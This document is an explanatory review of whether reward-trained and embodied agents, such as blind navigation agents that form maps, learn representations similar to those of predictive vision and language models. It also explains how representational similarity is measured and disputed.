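# What reinforcement-learning and embodied agents represent, compared with predictive models

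## The question and how representations are compared

A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, one per artificial neuron. The list produced for a photograph of a dog is the network's representation of that photograph. The part of the network that turns raw pixels or text into this representation is called an encoder. Similar inputs usually have similar representations. For example, a language model's representation of "dog" is close to those of "pet", "bark" and "furry" and far from that of "molasses" (*Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, Quanta Magazine).

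Researchers asking whether different networks arrive at the same representations have mostly studied predictive models, which learn by predicting missing or future parts of their data, such as a hidden patch of an image or the next word of a text. The question here is whether networks that learn by acting represent the world in the same way. These include reward-trained agents, which try actions and receive a score for the outcome, and embodied agents, which sense and act from a position in a real or simulated space. Many agents are both. Their representations might be convergent (similar to those of predictive models), divergent (organised differently) or impoverished (limited to the part of the world that their task requires).

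### Four training signals in one corridor

Take a robot vacuum cleaner in a corridor four squares long, with its charger on the rightmost square. The state is the situation the robot is in, here the square it stands on. It has two actions, left and right. Reaching the charger earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step earns nothing. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its action in each state, and the best policy here is short: go right. The value function estimates the total future reward from each state. Reinforcement learning, the method of training by trial and reward, usually shrinks later rewards by a factor γ per step, so that the total from time *t* onwards is

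$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

in the notation of Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. With γ = 0.9 and a policy of always going right, the square next to the charger has a value of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the far end of the corridor 0.81.

Now suppose the robot has no access to square numbers and receives only camera images of a corridor with patterned wallpaper. The information its network has to keep from those images depends on how the network learns.

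If the network learns to predict the next camera frame, it has to represent the wallpaper, because wallpaper fills most of the frame. If it learns a policy from reward, it can discard nearly everything, because a network that outputs "right" for every image is already perfect. Learning a value function requires somewhat more information, since the network must estimate how far away the charger is, but it still doesn't need to represent the wallpaper unless the pattern happens to indicate the distance.

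Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy recorded actions, with no reward and no trial and error. If the recordings come from a person who steered the robot around a rug, the network has to represent the rug, whether or not rugs affect the reward. A world model, finally, predicts what follows an action in a given situation. It has to represent that moving left from the second square leads to the first, which the go-right policy never needs to do. It may also represent the wallpaper, depending on whether it has to predict whole images or only a summary of them.

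Real systems mix these signals. One of the six classes of method in Echchahed and Castro's survey is auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions that an agent learns to make while also learning to earn reward. So reward alone may not have shaped the representation of an agent described as "reward-trained".

### Why agents might converge with predictive models, and why they might not

The best-known argument for convergence is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on one shared statistical model of the world behind the data. The name compares images and texts to the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave, which are all the prisoners can see of the objects outside.

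Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a standard set of tasks had representations more similar to one another. They also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures.

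They give three reasons to expect different networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. Larger networks are more likely to find the best available representation, if one exists. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, which rules out more of the alternatives. There is also a proof for one idealised family of learners, which judge whether two observations occurred close together in time. The similarity between two of their representations comes to equal, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often the two events occur together than chance would predict. That quantity depends only on the events, so pictures and texts of the same events should lead to the same similarities. However, the proof assumes that every observation completely determines the underlying event, which is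 not true of captions.

The hypothesis also applies to agents, since maximising reward is another training objective and a household robot that cooks, cleans and fetches must serve many tasks with one representation, as a language model does. It therefore predicts that broadly trained agents will converge with predictive models. It predicts little about narrow agents, because Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems optimised for many tasks and allow that a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts detached from reality. They also concede that robotics had not yet shown the same convergence. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) points out that almost all the evidence comes from data that a network observes, whereas a robot must produce motion. Direct tests on acting systems are recent. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) compares an instruction-following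 agent with language models, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines whether world models converge.

There is reason to expect reward-trained networks to diverge from predictive models, because reward puts pressure on a network to keep only what bears on the choice of action. Echchahed and Castro's survey gives the example of a self-driving car, which may be able to detect the colour of buildings and the species of roadside trees but needs only information relevant to driving, such as the positions and speeds of other vehicles. This suggests that the network's representation would leave out much of the scene, and it may also be organised differently. The survey describes a good representation for control as one in which neighbouring points have similar values, even if the raw inputs look nothing alike. A child stepping into the road and a crate falling off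 a lorry would then be close together, because both call for braking. Training a language model puts little pressure on it to place them close together, so the two representations would diverge.

An agent may also need information that some predictive models can ignore. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) treat the camera's viewpoint as a nuisance when matching images with text, since no caption determines it, but they note that a model acting through a camera must track it. Their main theorem concerns encoders that learn to give matching representations to paired inputs. In an idealised setting, encoders trained separately on images and on text arrive at the same representation, up to a rotation, provided that each pair consists of two observations of related scenes (two photographs, or two captions) and that the pairing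 follows the same pattern in both media. The analysis leaves out world models that predict the result of an action, so the strongest theoretical support for convergence does not cover the systems discussed here.

Their experiments also suggest that the training objective still matters in large networks. A text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained on pairs of captions of the same image, matched a standard vision model better (0.184 on the measure used by Huh and colleagues) than a language model with 72 billion parameters did (0.154). If two ways of learning from text can differ that much, learning from reward probably makes a difference too.

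### Reading a representation and comparing two

Researchers have two kinds of tool: probes, which extract a given fact from one representation, and similarity measures, which compare two representations as wholes. An invented example with five items shows how they work and how easily they give conflicting results. Suppose network A learned from text and network B learned from lifting things, and each represents an item as a single number. B's number is the item's weight in tens of grams.

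| Item | Value in A | Two nearest in A | Value in B | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0 | pear, tennis ball | 15 | cricket ball, pear | pear |
| pear | 1 | apple, tennis ball | 18 | cricket ball, apple | apple |
| tennis ball | 3 | cricket ball, pear | 6 | apple, cricket ball | cricket ball |
| cricket ball | 4.5 | tennis ball, pear | 16 | apple, pear | pear |
| hammer | 10 | cricket ball, tennis ball | 50 | pear, cricket ball | cricket ball |

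A probe is a small model trained to output some fact *y* from a frozen representation *h*. It is usually linear, *y* = *w*·*h* + *b*, and training adjusts only *w* and *b*. If *y* is whether an item is a fruit, any cut-off between 1 and 3 gives the right answer in network A. In network B, the cricket ball lies between the apple and the pear, so no single cut-off works and the linear probe fails. A more flexible probe could learn that 15 and 18 mean fruit, though with five items this is just memorisation. Probe results therefore depend on how much the probe itself can compute, and a sound test uses items the probe was not trained on, with an untrained network as a baseline.

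The bigger limitation is that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. For example, a probe could well recover the wallpaper from the vacuum cleaner's policy network because the early layers had not discarded it, even if the robot went right whatever the wallpaper looked like.

Nearest-neighbour overlap asks whether two networks put the same items close together. For each of *n* items, find its *k* nearest neighbours in each representation, count how many the two lists share, divide by *k*, and average:

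$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the *k* items nearest to item *i* in network A. An overlap score can be interpreted only if *k* and the number of items, *n*, are known. With *k* = 2, every item in the table shares one neighbour out of two, so the overlap is 0.5. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two unrelated representations would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which here is also 0.5. With *k* = 1 the overlap is zero, and with *k* = 4 it is 1 whatever the networks have learned, because every item then has all the others as neighbours.

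Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, takes all the distances into account. Kornblith and colleagues brought it into use for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). For each network, build a table *K* of the inner products between every pair of items (a measure of how similar their lists of numbers are) and centre it so that rows and columns average zero. Then multiply the two centred tables entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the sizes of the tables:

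$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle \bar K_A, \bar K_B\rangle}{\lVert \bar K_A\rVert\,\lVert \bar K_B\rVert}$$

CKA runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either representation leaves it unchanged. For the five items it is 0.69, even though the neighbours match no better than chance. The score is high because the hammer lies far from everything else in both networks, and large distances dominate the sum. Without the hammer, CKA drops to 0.08. Huh and colleagues preferred nearest-neighbour overlap for a related reason: it hardly matters whether two networks agree on the exact similarity between things as unlike as an orange and Bill Gates.

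Canonical correlation is more permissive. It finds the weighted sum of A's neurons and the weighted sum of B's neurons that correlate best across the items, then the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on, and summarises the correlations. In the example, with one number per network, this is the ordinary correlation, 0.83. Any invertible linear map of a representation leaves the score unchanged, so canonical correlation can detect the same information in a stretched or sheared form. But when a network has at least as many neurons as there are items, its neurons can in general be weighted to fit any pattern across the items, and no measure this permissive can then tell two representations apart. This result comes from Kornblith and colleagues, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) applies it to the Platonic debate. *Similarity and Matching of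 Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that, given two copies of one network trained from different random starting weights, CKA identifies the corresponding layers but the canonical-correlation measures do not.

These scores don't measure how a network uses its representation. Two robots could have networks with identical geometry up to the last layer and still turn in opposite directions if one network's last layer had its signs reversed. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also cites work in which networks behave alike although their internal representations do not match.

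To find out what a network uses, one has to change its representation and see what happens to the output. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, did this across models. For each word, they computed the direction inside a network that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a rotation from the directions of a text-only language model to those of a vision-language model. To test it, they took the difference between the language model's directions for "elephant" and "dog", neither of which was used in the fitting, rotated it, and added the result to the vision-language model's representation of a photograph of a dog. The model's answer changed from "dog" to "elephant". This is better evidence that the models work in a similar way than any similarity score. However, all 45 of their models work with language, images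 or both, and none is an agent trained to control a body.

### The dispute of 2026

In the comparison of vision and language models that made the Platonic hypothesis famous, Huh and colleagues measured nearest-neighbour overlap on 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, with *k* = 10. Overlap rose with the quality of the language model but reached only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement.

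Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set. In a set of a thousand pictures, a vision model and a language model may share a nearest neighbour for a car simply because the set has few other cars. In a set of millions, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap at *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large sets, so set size alone does not explain the fall. When *k* grew in proportion to the set, the overlap between vision and language held steady. Longer captions raised the overlap only up to 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse categories but arrange the detail within them differently.

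They also tested whether newer language models continue the upward trend. The newer models do not continue it on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, where the line fitted to the older models predicts their alignment worse than a flat average would. The trend partly continues on two benchmarks that are closer to plain text prediction.

Gröger and colleagues object that wide networks get higher CKA scores by chance alone, and that deep networks' scores rise further when researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions many times, recomputing the score each time, and counting only the amount by which the original score exceeded the shuffled ones. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap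 stayed near 0.85. They propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall geometry.

In a later paper, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that a global structure, the shortest network of links that connects all the items, also converges, while exact distances converge much less at any scale. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) responded to all of these papers in *From Plato to Aristotle*. About 88% of the links that vision and language models share in such a network link an item to its nearest neighbour, so You and colleagues were largely measuring neighbour overlap again. The collapse in large sets is at least partly due to scale, since the ten nearest neighbours out of a million are much closer than the ten nearest out of a thousand. Shuffling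 after picking the best layer can itself destroy a trend. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend kept its sign at layers fixed in advance.

Agreement between vision and language on coarse neighbourhoods looks solid, agreement on fine detail looks weak, and global convergence is an open question. For comparisons with agents, the most useful part of the dispute is Koepke and colleagues' use of same-kind pairs as a baseline. An overlap of 0.1 between an agent and a language model is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between two agents, and between two language models, on the same items.

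### What would count as each answer

An agent's representation is convergent with a predictive model's if, on the same inputs, the two match about as closely as those of two predictive models of similar quality, and clearly more closely than shuffled pairs. Probes should also recover roughly the same facts from both.

An agent's representation is impoverished relative to a predictive model's if a probe can read everything from the predictive model that it can read from the agent, plus some facts that it cannot read from the agent. Nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA cannot establish this alone, because they give the same score whichever network comes first and so cannot show which one lacks information. A low score is compatible with both impoverishment and divergence, and distinguishing them requires probes or maps fitted in both directions.

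The result is divergent if both networks keep a rich representation but organise it differently. Each may hold facts that the other lacks, or both may hold the same facts but group the items differently. In either case, agents agree well with other agents, and predictive models with other predictive models. In Koepke and colleagues' account, vision and language are divergent in this sense at the level of fine detail but close to convergent at the level of categories, so the result of a comparison can depend on the level examined. It also holds only for the inputs tested, since two networks may match on kitchen scenes but differ on traffic scenes.

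If a study finds a difference or similarity between an agent and a predictive model, researchers have to consider five confounds before attributing it to acting or to reward.

- The data may differ. An agent usually learns from on-policy data, experience that it generates itself, which changes as its policy changes and may cover one building or one game. A language model reads much of the internet. Amount matters as well as content: Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text-embedding models agree more closely on frequent words than on rare ones.
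- The objective may differ in more ways than "reward or prediction". Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simple model, two predictive learners with different contrastive objectives end up with the same order of distances but with a CKA below 1, however much data they have.
- The inputs and the architecture may differ. A network that receives depth readings has different information from one that receives captions, and a wide network scores higher on uncorrected CKA than a narrow one.
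- The starting weights may account for the result. Many robot controllers begin as a trained vision or language model, and any resemblance to predictive models may then be left over from that earlier training. Random starting weights can matter too: in a linear network that Shi and colleagues analyse, they keep two training runs from reaching a CKA of 1 even with unlimited data.
- The choice of measure may decide the outcome, as it did with the hammer. This includes the choice of layer, of *k*, of the number of items and of any correction for chance. Even the preparation of the numbers counts, since Bangachev and colleagues found that subtracting each network's average representation and rescaling to equal length consistently raised the agreement between models.

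## Blind navigation agents that build maps

A blind agent has to remember where the walls are, so it is a good first case for studying what agents learn to represent from reward alone. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents could sense only their own movement. The researchers conclude that the agents build maps, meaning spatial representations good enough to support shortcuts.

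### Reaching a point in an unseen house

At the start of each run, the agent receives its goal as coordinates, such as 5 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees either way, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. A noise-free sensor reports its position and heading relative to the start, so the agent only has to work out where the walls are.

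The agent's recurrent network carries 3,072 numbers from one step to the next as its memory, which starts empty in every run. Nothing in the architecture resembles a map, and there are no auxiliary training tasks. The reward for each step is the reduction in distance to the goal, minus a small time penalty. The agent also gets a bonus for stopping in the right place. Training took about two billion steps in 483 houses.

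This training signal still provides a lot of information. The simulator measures distance to the goal along the shortest walkable route, so the agent loses reward for a step that brings it closer in a straight line but deeper into a dead end. The network must also estimate the value function, which here depends largely on the remaining walking distance. Both the reward and the value estimation encourage the network to represent the layout, although the agent receives no reward during testing.

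In 18 new houses, the agent reached the goal in 95.1% of runs. Wijmans and colleagues measured its efficiency as

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{d_i}{\max(d_i,\,l_i)}$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if run *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails, $d_i$ is the length of the shortest route and $l_i$ the length of the agent's walk. Reaching a goal 10 metres away by a 16-metre walk scores 62.5%, and the agent averaged 62.9%. An agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to visible surfaces, had a similar success rate (94.0%) but an efficiency of 83.0%. A hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored only 46%, even with an oracle telling it which way to turn at each wall.

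The blind agent also spends most of its time following walls. When Wijmans and colleagues trained the same network in a single house with fixed coordinates, it learned the shortest routes instead and failed every run in a new house. Wall-following seems to be a way of exploring that helps only when the house is unfamiliar.

### What the agent remembers

The agent has no touch sensor, but a forward move that barely changes its position implies a collision. A linear probe of the agent's memory detected collisions with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. This does not show that the agent has a map, because the last action and two successive positions are enough to detect a collision.

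To find out how far back the agent's useful memory goes, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt the memory at every step from only the last *k* observations. With *k* = 1, the agent almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until *k* was about 1,000, a span in which the agent typically travels 89 metres. Because this test alters the memory and measures the behaviour, it shows that the agent uses old information, which a probe cannot show.

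The 1,000-step figure is approximate, because cutting the memory puts the network in a situation that did not occur in training. Agents trained with a limited memory did better than agents whose memory was cut after training. But even agents trained with a limit of 256 steps, the largest that Wijmans and colleagues could feasibly train, did worse than an agent with unlimited memory.

### The memory transplant

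An agent with a long memory could still be storing a list of past moves rather than the layout of the house. The transplant experiment tests this by giving one agent's memory to another. The first agent walks from a start S to a target T. A second agent, with the same architecture and sensors, then starts at S with the first agent's final memory instead of an empty one, and has to reach T. Wijmans and colleagues trained the second agent by reward to use such memories, while leaving the first agent unchanged. They tested both agents in houses new to them, so anything the second agent initially knows about the house comes from the first agent's walk.

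The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first, but this 22-point gain overstates the memory's contribution. A version of the second agent trained and tested with an empty memory scored roughly 72%, about 13 points lower than with the memory but still higher than the first agent. It beat the first agent partly because the second agent's test omits the 5% of runs in which the first agent never arrived. Omitting those runs would by itself raise the first agent's score to about 66%. The remaining six points or so presumably come from other differences in training or starting conditions.

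The 13 points are a solid result because a second control rules out the most obvious alternative, that a recurrent network stores a usable layout merely by receiving a sequence of positions. Wijmans and colleagues moved an untrained network along the first agent's path and transplanted the resulting memory. It helped no more than an empty one, so a network has to learn to store a usable layout.

The transplanted memory was equally useful for the return journey from T to S, which a list of moves would not obviously support. The second agent also took shortcuts across floor the first agent had never touched, for example by cutting the corner of a room. In runs where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path lay on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point the first had visited, and 0.55 metres on the return journey. Even with its position sensor switched off, a second agent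 could often complete journeys of up to 5 metres using only the transplanted memory.

The second agent acts as a very flexible probe that outputs a route. The experiment shows that the memory contains enough about the layout to guide navigation, but not that the first agent navigates the same way. The memory-cutting test makes it plausible that it does, since the first agent clearly depends on old information of some kind.

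### A map with the detours missing

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a non-linear decoder to turn the agent's final memory into a floor plan of the walkable space within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by its overlap with the true one, which is the area the two share divided by the area that either covers. The average overlap was 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for an untrained network moved along the same paths.

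The decoder supplies some of this information itself. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall that the agent had never touched, as in a corridor. It can predict such walls because its own training set shows how houses are usually built. The untrained baseline controls for this, so the 20-point difference reflects what the agent learned to store.

The map is also selective. In a hand-labelled sample of 216 runs, 62% contained at least one detour in which the agent looped back on itself, and detours averaged 101 steps. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to recover the agent's past positions, and the errors were larger for positions on detours than elsewhere on the path. They describe the agent as forgetting its detours, and suggest that this is partly why a second agent with the same memory takes shortcuts.

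It is less certain that the agent forgets detours than that it builds a map. A decoder with incomplete information will tend to guess steady progress, and that guess is most wrong on a detour, whether or not the memory treats detours specially. The agent's shortcuts don't show that it forgets detours either, because a complete map would also allow them. Still, one would expect an agent trained on reward to store its experience selectively, because a dead end matters to it only as a place to avoid on the way to its goal.

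### Agents that can see

If learning to navigate by reward naturally produced maps, an agent with better sensors should have one too. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the map decoding on an agent with a depth camera, and their two measures disagreed. The maps decoded from the trained agent overlapped the true floor plan slightly less than those from an untrained network (40.1% against 42.9%), but their accuracy averaged over walkable and blocked areas was higher (61.8% against 53.1%). The transplant was not feasible, because sighted agents already navigate so efficiently that a second agent would have little room to improve.

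The proposed explanation is that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution. An agent with a camera can look for a gap and walk through it, so it may need only a sparse record of which places connect and can rely on vision for the rest. This is still a conjecture, because the sighted agent was also trained in different houses and had a large image-processing network. But the experiment undermines any simple rule that more sensory information leads to a richer map in memory.

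Later work also suggests that reward alone does not reliably produce spatial memory. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to survive in a large simulated landscape by finding food and water and avoiding predators. The agents could see their immediate surroundings but were not given their position. Linear probes could recover an agent's position relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future, but only if training included an auxiliary task of predicting that position. When agents were trained on reward alone, the probes did no better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large arenas.

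The contrast with the blind agents has at least two possible explanations. The blind agents are given their position and have to store only the walls, whereas the foragers have to track their own position. The probes also differ, since Wijmans and colleagues used non-linear decoders for maps and past positions, and these can recover much more than linear ones. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a linear probe of a language model acting in an 11-by-11 grid world identified 39.1% of the squares correctly, and a non-linear probe identified 75.7%. The foragers may have stored position in a form that a linear probe misses, although their poorer performance in large arenas suggests that they lacked this information.

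Other navigation agents do retain some spatial history. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a reward-trained agent flies a simulated aircraft among intruders. Linear probes recovered its position and its distance to the nearest intruder from ten steps earlier (0.72 to 0.84 on the paper's decodability score), and less well from 30 steps earlier (0.55 to 0.64). *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studies transformers trained to do reinforcement learning from the experience in their input. They arranged their representations of a grid world's squares like the grid itself, but only after enough of that experience. The maze agents in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) switch from roundabout to near-shortest routes if they keep their memory between attempts. This behaviour is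 weaker evidence, because a memorised route could produce the same improvement.

### Networks trained to track position

The nearest predictive counterparts are networks that learn to estimate their position from their own movements, a task called path integration. Brains do this too, apparently with the help of grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at any point of a regular hexagonal lattice. In *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network on simulated rodent walks in a square arena. At each step the network received its speed and turning rate, and it was trained to output the activity of artificial place cells, each of which responds to one location, and of head-direction cells. In one layer, 25.2% of the units became grid-like. No units became grid-like without regularisation, such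 as randomly silencing half of the layer's units during training.

The grid-like units therefore came from supervised training with the correct position as the target. Banino and colleagues introduced reward afterwards, when they connected this network to a second one that chose the actions and learned by reinforcement. The combined agent took shortcuts as soon as they opened.

Banino and colleagues found direct evidence that their agent uses its spatial representation. When they replaced the stored code for the goal with the code for a random location, the agent went straight to that location and circled it. The average score fell to 126.1 when they silenced the most grid-like units in the goal code, compared with 152.5 when they silenced other units. So a policy trained by reward can make good use of a spatial code that a different objective produced, but these experiments give little evidence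 about whether reward would have produced that code.

Even training on path integration may not reliably produce grid-like units. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks on the task. Most learned to locate themselves to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units, even though a single unit above the threshold was enough to count. The outcome depended on how the target position was encoded. Plain coordinates produced no grid cells, and neither did realistic place cells with a single smooth bump of activity. Lattices appeared with artificial place cells that had a ring of inhibition around the bump, but only for particular settings. The width of the bump determined the spacing of the lattice.

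Several rebuttals followed from both sides. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, argue that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the dispute and find more agreement than it suggests. They conclude that grid cells do emerge when a network must track position, encode it precisely for a non-linear decoder, and keep its activity low and non-negative. They also report concerns that the units Banino and colleagues found are no more grid-like than smoothed noise. In some later networks with clear grid cells, position is tracked by other units that respond in parallel bands, and the network can work without the grid cells.

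Two networks can hold the same information in different codes. Almost all of the 11,000 networks encode position, so a probe for position would give similar results across them. Their individual units would still differ, even though the networks share a task and much of their design. If a reward-trained agent and a predictive model use different codes, that is therefore only weak evidence that reward caused the difference.

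### Networks trained to predict the next view

A network can also form a map by learning to predict images, without being given positions. In *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, Gornet and Thomson (2023) simulated a walker taking the shortest path between random points in a 40-by-65-unit landscape in the video game Minecraft. A network received the sequence of views and learned to predict the next one. It received no reward and did not control where the walker went.

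A decoder recovered position from the network's representation with an average error of about 5 distance units. Places farther apart on the ground also tended to be farther apart in the representation. Individual units in the network responded to localised regions, much like place cells, and each unit's region covered about a tenth of the landscape on average.

Gornet and Thomson compared this predictor with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reproduce a single image. For 80% of views, the position error was below 7.3 units with the predictor and below 13.1 with the autoencoder. In a circular corridor containing two identical red rooms, only the predictor told the rooms apart. They prove that no method could distinguish the rooms from one image, since identical inputs must give identical outputs. But the autoencoder did not receive the preceding views, so the two networks differed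 in their input as well as their objective. A network trained to reproduce a whole sequence of views might also tell the rooms apart.

The two kinds of map form under different conditions. Gornet and Thomson's predictor was trained and tested in one landscape and could store the layout in its weights over many passes, whereas the blind agent has to build its map of an unknown house in memory, within a single run. A blind agent trained in a single house would be a closer match, and it did learn the shortest routes there, but the map decoding covers only agents trained in many houses. Recent predictive models complicate the comparison further. *Self-motion as a structural prior* (2025), for instance, combines next-view prediction with an output for position and a constraint based on the agent's own movement, so its map would not be evidence about view prediction alone.

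### What a matched comparison would need

The three main studies differ on nearly everything that could affect a map.

| | Wijmans and colleagues | Banino and colleagues, first stage | Gornet and Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Reward for approaching the goal | Correct position and heading | Next image |
| Input | Goal, own position and heading | Speed and turning | Sequence of views |
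| Who chooses the path | The agent | A simulation of rodent walks | A path-planning program |
| Place of testing | New houses | The training arena | The training landscape |

An agent's experience may matter as much as its training objective. Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, kept the architecture, the predictive objective and the maze fixed, and varied only how often the agent switched from exploring to seeking reward. Agents that explored covered more of the maze than those that mostly sought reward. They also learned its connections more accurately, and their representations were organised more clearly by depth in the maze and direction of travel. A reward-trained agent could therefore have a poor map because of where it went, and a predictive model trained on the same walks might be no better.

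The blind agents would be convenient for a first comparison between reinforcement learning and prediction. Researchers could save all the experience that an agent generates in training and replay it, in the same order, to a second network with the same architecture and inputs. That network would learn to predict the position that follows each action. Accurate prediction requires anticipating collisions, so remembering every wall, including those on detours, would help. A third network could learn to copy the agent's actions, and a fourth could stay untrained. Rewarding another agent only on arrival would remove the reward's hints about walking distance.

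All of these networks would follow identical paths through new houses, and the same decoders would try to recover the floor plan and past positions from each network's memory. If the only difference is that the detours can also be decoded from the predictor's memory, the agent's representation is poorer than the predictor's. Training several networks of each kind would provide a baseline for how much two networks of the same kind differ.

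Repeating the experiment with depth cameras would test Wijmans and colleagues' explanation that their sighted agent lacks a map because it has easier ways to reach its goal. A predictor with a camera must still remember the room behind it to predict what will appear when the agent turns around. If the explanation is right, the predictor should have a map even though the agent does not.

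## Reward-trained agents compared with one another

Two reward-trained agents may represent the same room differently if they learned different tasks, or learned the same task with different algorithms. If they do, neither can stand for reward-trained agents in general in a comparison with predictive models. The evidence so far suggests that a small change of task makes little difference to an agent's visual encoder. The choice of algorithm can matter more, and so can the part of the agent that researchers examine.

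### Agents that look for different objects

Before the work on blind agents, Wijmans, Straub and colleagues tested whether an agent's task affects its visual encoder (*Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks*, 2020). Their agents looked for objects in detailed scans of real rooms. At each step, an agent received a colour image of its view and a code for its target, such as a fridge. It earned reward for getting closer to the target and for having a good view of it when it stopped.

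The researchers split the target objects at random into two halves, A and B. They trained several networks to find the objects in A and several others to find those in B, each from different random starting weights (a different "seed"). As a baseline, they used pairs of networks trained on the same task. With five networks per task, for example, there are 25 pairs that cross tasks and 20 that do not. The effect of the task is the difference between the two kinds of pair:

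$$\Delta = D(A,B) - \frac{D(A)+D(B)}{2}$$

Here $D(A,B)$ is the average distance across tasks, and $D(A)$ and $D(B)$ are the averages within each task. The distance comes from a weighted form of canonical correlation,

$$D = 1 - \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k \rho_k}{\sum_k \alpha_k}$$

where $\rho_k$ is the *k*-th canonical correlation and the weight $\alpha_k$ is larger for patterns that account for more of the network's activity.

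Distances between agents trained on different tasks were about the same as distances between agents trained on the same task, so changing the target objects had no measurable effect beyond that of changing the random seed. Wijmans and colleagues found the same in four other scanned environments and with a second encoder architecture. The result also held for agents that had to reach given coordinates, when the two tasks used the same apartment with different furniture.

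The researchers acknowledge, however, that the two tasks were very similar. Both groups of agents moved through the same rooms, received much the same images and learned from the same kind of reward. An agent looking for the fridge also has to detect the sofa so that it can walk around it.

Each agent also learned to find many objects, and this variety may have made the networks more alike. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports this effect in networks trained without reward. The CKA between networks with different tasks rose substantially when each network learned two tasks instead of one, and levelled off at two or three. Among single-task networks, those trained on a distance task were consistently less similar to the rest. Even networks trained on the same task could differ considerably from seed to seed.

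Canonical correlation may also have hidden a real difference, because it can fail to match the layers of networks that differ only in their random seed. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used it to compare two language models that differed only in this way. They found that the seventh layer of one model was farther from the seventh layer of the other than from any other layer of its own network. Such a large seed effect could mask a moderate effect of the task.

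CKA matched layers better but was insensitive to lost information. Ding and colleagues deleted the directions along which a representation varies, starting with the least important. They had to delete 97% of them before CKA showed a larger change than a new random seed causes. By then, a probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. A third measure, which rotates one representation to fit the other and scores the remaining mismatch, did reasonably well on both tests.

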